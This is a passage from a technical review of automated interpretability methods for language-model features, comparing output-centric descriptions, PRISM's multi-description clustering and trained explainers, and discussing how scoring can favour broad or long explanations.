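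The reward uses only the highest activation, so a broad explanation may score as well as the exact one. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop", and a model writes ten texts from the explanation "the word 'stop'". If each text has a one-in-ten chance of containing either phrase, there is a 65% chance that at least one activates the feature. Using the average activation would separate the broad and exact explanations much better, but neither measure would penalize the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'".

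The trained explainer also gave similar labels to unrelated features less often. In a sample of 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of these collisions was 15.9% for the default Neuronpedia labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "Technical terms related to databases and software development", while the trained explainer's label specified code for filling and migrating databases. The collision rate is a useful check for over-general labels, but not for false ones. If we shuffled the labels among the features, most pairs would still be different, so the rate would probably remain low.

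Besides the extra compute, this method needs an explainer whose activation vectors have the same length as the subject model's. *SAEVerbalizer* also explains features from their directions instead of from passages, but it avoids this requirement by using a small adapter for features from other language models.

### What a feature makes the model write

Passages show when a feature fires, but they may not show how it affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore give the explainer evidence of that effect, using two methods. The one that needs less compute multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method amplifies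 the feature on 32 short prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

One feature fires mainly in sentences about business and financial competition, so an explainer that saw only those sentences might label it "competition". When researchers amplify it, the model becomes more likely to write about war. These findings suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would show alone.

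Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated descriptions with an input test and an output test, similar to the input and output scores above. Descriptions based on passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

Output evidence can also make a description more general. In a comparison of the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests, the output-based description was more abstract in 23 cases. The two descriptions were similar in 41 cases, complemented each other in another 23, and had no clear relation in 13.

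A description could pass both tests without being informative, as "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts" did. The input test requires only that the feature activate more, on average, on sentences that fit the description than on neutral ones, and the output test compares the feature with two random ones. A vague description can pass both if the alternatives fit even less well.

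Paulo and colleagues note that a strong enough amplification is trivially easy to describe, because it can make the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt. Both studies therefore control how far amplification shifts the model's next-token probabilities. At a suitable strength, the model's outputs can help explain features that seem to have no simple pattern in their inputs. For one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explanation based on input passages scored only 0.6 on detection, but the feature makes the model write words associated with reputation.

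Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used evidence about features' outputs to activate features that had seemed never to fire. They activated 576 of 1,850 such features, but sentences written from descriptions of their outputs activated only 70. A start-of-text marker followed by one of the listed tokens was enough to activate 423. The comparison is uneven because the researchers tried many more token combinations than sentences. Still, a list of tokens can be more useful for finding a feature's inputs than a fluent description of its outputs.

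### Several descriptions for one feature

When a feature has several unrelated meanings, a one-sentence explainer has to either describe one meaning and miss the others or find a phrase broad enough to cover them all. To avoid this, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster from its 20 most activating passages.

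An earlier study marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave the same neuron several descriptions, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These descriptions show more of what the neuron does, but each is still broad, and together they would lead a reader to expect the neuron to fire on a great deal of English text.

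A method that writes several descriptions has several chances to score well. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, but the best of five descriptions taken from other features reached 0.65. The average over all five was 0.65 for the real descriptions and 0.52 for the mismatched ones. So the descriptions contain information about the right neuron, but comparing PRISM's best description with another method's only description would exaggerate PRISM's advantage.

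Another drawback of PRISM is its fixed number of clusters, which gives a feature with one meaning five descriptions of it. PRISM can detect the repetition from the descriptions' similarity, but a reader still has to go through them. The method also ignores activations below the top 1%, where further meanings may appear. Smaller explainers produced generic descriptions even after the evidence was sorted, so sorting doesn't make up for a weak explainer.

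### What greater specificity costs

A more specific explanation may score better because it is longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives a model more chances to include at least one activating token when it writes test sentences. They also found that results got worse when a language model condensed several descriptions into one. This may be because the condensed description lost real information, or only because it gave the model fewer chances to include an activating token.

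An example from *SAEExplainer* could involve both. Neuronpedia described a feature in 11 words as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. The trained explainer used 30 words and named the Dart programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. Text written from the longer explanation contained all of these and activated the feature at 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. This is strong evidence that something on the list activates the feature, but a reader can't tell which items matter.

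Scores could also favour explanations written in the scorer's own style. Paulo and colleagues found little sign of this when Llama 70B scored explanations from different sources. Its own explanations had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.74 for those written by people. On simulation, the human explanations scored 0.36 and Llama's scored 0.29, so an explainer's progress may show up on only one of the tests. The human result came from only 100 features, though, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts did much worse than the automated methods on detection when Claude Haiku was the scorer.

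The loss of recall is harder to detect, because tests on generated text don't check for cases the explanation misses. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5's explanation was that it responds to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. The trained explainer's explanation was that the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles activated it at 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. These results rule out GPT-5's explanation as written, but they don't show that the word has to be in a film title. If the feature also fires on "She hates Paris" in an ordinary letter, the trained explainer's explanation is too narrow.
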